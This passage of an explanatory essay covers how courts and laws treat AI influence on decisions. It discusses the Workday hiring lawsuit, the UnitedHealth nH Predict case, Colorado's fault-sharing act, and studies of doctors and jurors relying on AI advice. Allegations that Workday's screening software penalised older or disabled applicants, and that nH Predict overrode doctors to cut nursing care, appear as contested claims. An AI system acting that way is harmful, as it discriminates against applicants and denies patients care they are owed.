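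Workday replied that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a company can be liable under federal discrimination law as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found it plausible that employers had done so here, because the software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Software that only applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way" wouldn't count as taking part.

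Judge Lin asked Workday about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So if vendors couldn't be liable either, apparently nobody would be. This is a good reason for liability to cover vendors, though the vendor in that example is at fault because of what it knows and intends, not because its advice was influential.

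The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, set a low threshold for influence. Someone who got a "low" match score could qualify if the employer received the score, regardless of how much weight the employer gave it. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice needn't show that they would have got the job. Judge Lin noted that an applicant's qualifications could affect whether he can seek damages, so the more serious consequence may need more proof, as in Wisconsin.

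None of this establishes that Workday discriminated. At these stages the judge mostly asked whether the allegations were plausible. Workday later argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that are neutral on their face but affect older people more, and HR Dive reports that it cited two federal appeals courts that had agreed. The order that followed on 6 March 2026 changed little, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The age claim was still pending in November. The latest ruling on the claims, on 22 June 2026, lets most of them proceed, including one under California law and one alleging that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Judge Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't followed the right procedure to add it. Workday says that the claims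 are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

The dispute over influence is becoming more factual. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class actions on the other claims. The company argued that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

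That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who are rejected almost everywhere will report rejections from both groups even if the feature raised the rejection rate from 90% to 95%. Detecting such a rise would require comparing rejection rates for similar applications with and without the feature. The plaintiffs need that evidence too, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

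### A promise that clinicians would decide

Patients and the estates of deceased patients are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota over a tool called nH Predict. They allege that it overrode doctors' decisions and led the insurer to end cover for nursing care too early. The company denies this. A spokesperson said physicians make these decisions and the tool only helps plan recovery, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

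The threshold in this case comes from the insurer's plan documents, which the plaintiffs rely on because they state that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). On that theory, the court has to decide whether clinicians did so, which is close to California's test of human involvement. The insurer may have kept its promise if a clinician studied the patient's records and was then persuaded by the tool, but probably didn't if the clinician signed whatever the tool predicted. To recover the cost of care, a patient would presumably also have to show that the insurer should have covered it.

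The court hasn't decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In February 2025 a judge let some of the claims go ahead, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that this order doesn't decide the merits but lets the plaintiffs find out whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement. The latest ruling, a procedural one recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) on 1 September, allows UnitedHealth to add a defence that doesn't depend on how much the tool influenced anyone. The defence is based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator.

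### How Colorado divides the fault

Workday and its customers can each blame the other for a rejection. Under Colorado's new act, if a system materially influenced a decision that broke the state's existing discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the developer and the organisation that used the system, according to how much each was to blame.

Suppose the rejected bookkeeper proves unlawful discrimination and wins $50,000. The developer had trained its model to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which penalised women who had taken maternity leave, and the employer had ignored complaints about it. If the court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the employer, the developer owes $30,000 and the employer owes $20,000. The act doesn't itself make either of them responsible for the other's share. So if the developer is bankrupt, the bookkeeper may recover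 only $20,000, unless other law allows her to collect the rest from the employer.

The developer is liable under these rules only if its system materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the employer had chosen interviewees with a tool sold only for planning shifts, the developer would not be liable under this part of the act, but the employer would still be responsible for its own conduct.

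Large software companies often use contracts to make customers pay for legal claims. The act voids such a term where it would cover a company's own part in unlawful discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer misused the system. The developer and its customer can both still buy insurance.

Colorado has a single threshold for influence, but to win damages the bookkeeper must also prove discrimination, and the court must decide who was at fault. The low threshold is therefore much less risky for developers than it would be if influence alone were enough.

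The Federal Trade Commission still objects to the act. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the agency, in a policy statement proposed in July, says the liability rules press developers to alter their systems' outputs and that federal law may override the act. A developer might make its scores less accurate to avoid lawsuits, but it might also improve them by no longer penalising maternity leave. The objection is about what counts as discrimination, so raising the threshold for influence wouldn't answer it.

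### When following the advice is the careful choice

A person can be influenced by AI advice without being at fault, and it is sometimes careless to resist the advice. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* in October 2026, in which its diagnostic system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

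These figures limit how often a physician could be right to overrule the system. Suppose both diagnose the same 100 hard cases, and the system gets 83 right while the physician gets 36 right. She can be right where the system is wrong in at most 17 cases. If she gets all 17 right, both are right in 19 other cases and the system alone is right in 64. Even in this best case for her, the system is right in 64 (79%) of the 81 cases where exactly one of them is right. The same calculation gives 73% for the emergency cases.

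A physician who routinely rejected such advice would need a good reason. She might have one, since she can observe things in a real patient that a simulated case leaves out. Without such a reason, following the system would be the careful choice.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six tools, including COMPAS, that courts use to assess risk before trial. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 at distinguishing people who later missed court or were arrested again from everyone else, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They have some predictive value, but a judge who follows one against strong evidence in the file can't defend herself by pointing to its accuracy.

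The same degree of AI influence could be sensible in a hospital and reckless in a courtroom. A court deciding on fault should therefore look at what the organisation knew about the system's accuracy on similar cases, and whether the person making the decision had information the system lacked.

### How jurors see it

In the United States, juries often decide whether a professional was negligent. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who harmed a patient after receiving advice from an AI. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice didn't give him similar protection. Ordinary people don't seem to consider following an AI's advice careless in itself.

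People tend to judge a doctor's mistake more harshly if the doctor overruled a correct AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, compared with 73% when an AI had found the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too. People were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

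Both experiments used short written stories, and participants didn't hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ. But if the radiology result holds, lawyers will ask for the AI's output whenever a professional departed from it and was wrong. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to follow the AI even when she doubts it, much as judges in Kentucky became more lenient once they could put some of the blame on a recommendation. Liability can therefore increase the influence that the law is meant to measure. A hospital could reduce the pressure to follow the AI by recording the system's false-alarm rate and the radiologist's reasons for disagreeing while the case is still open.
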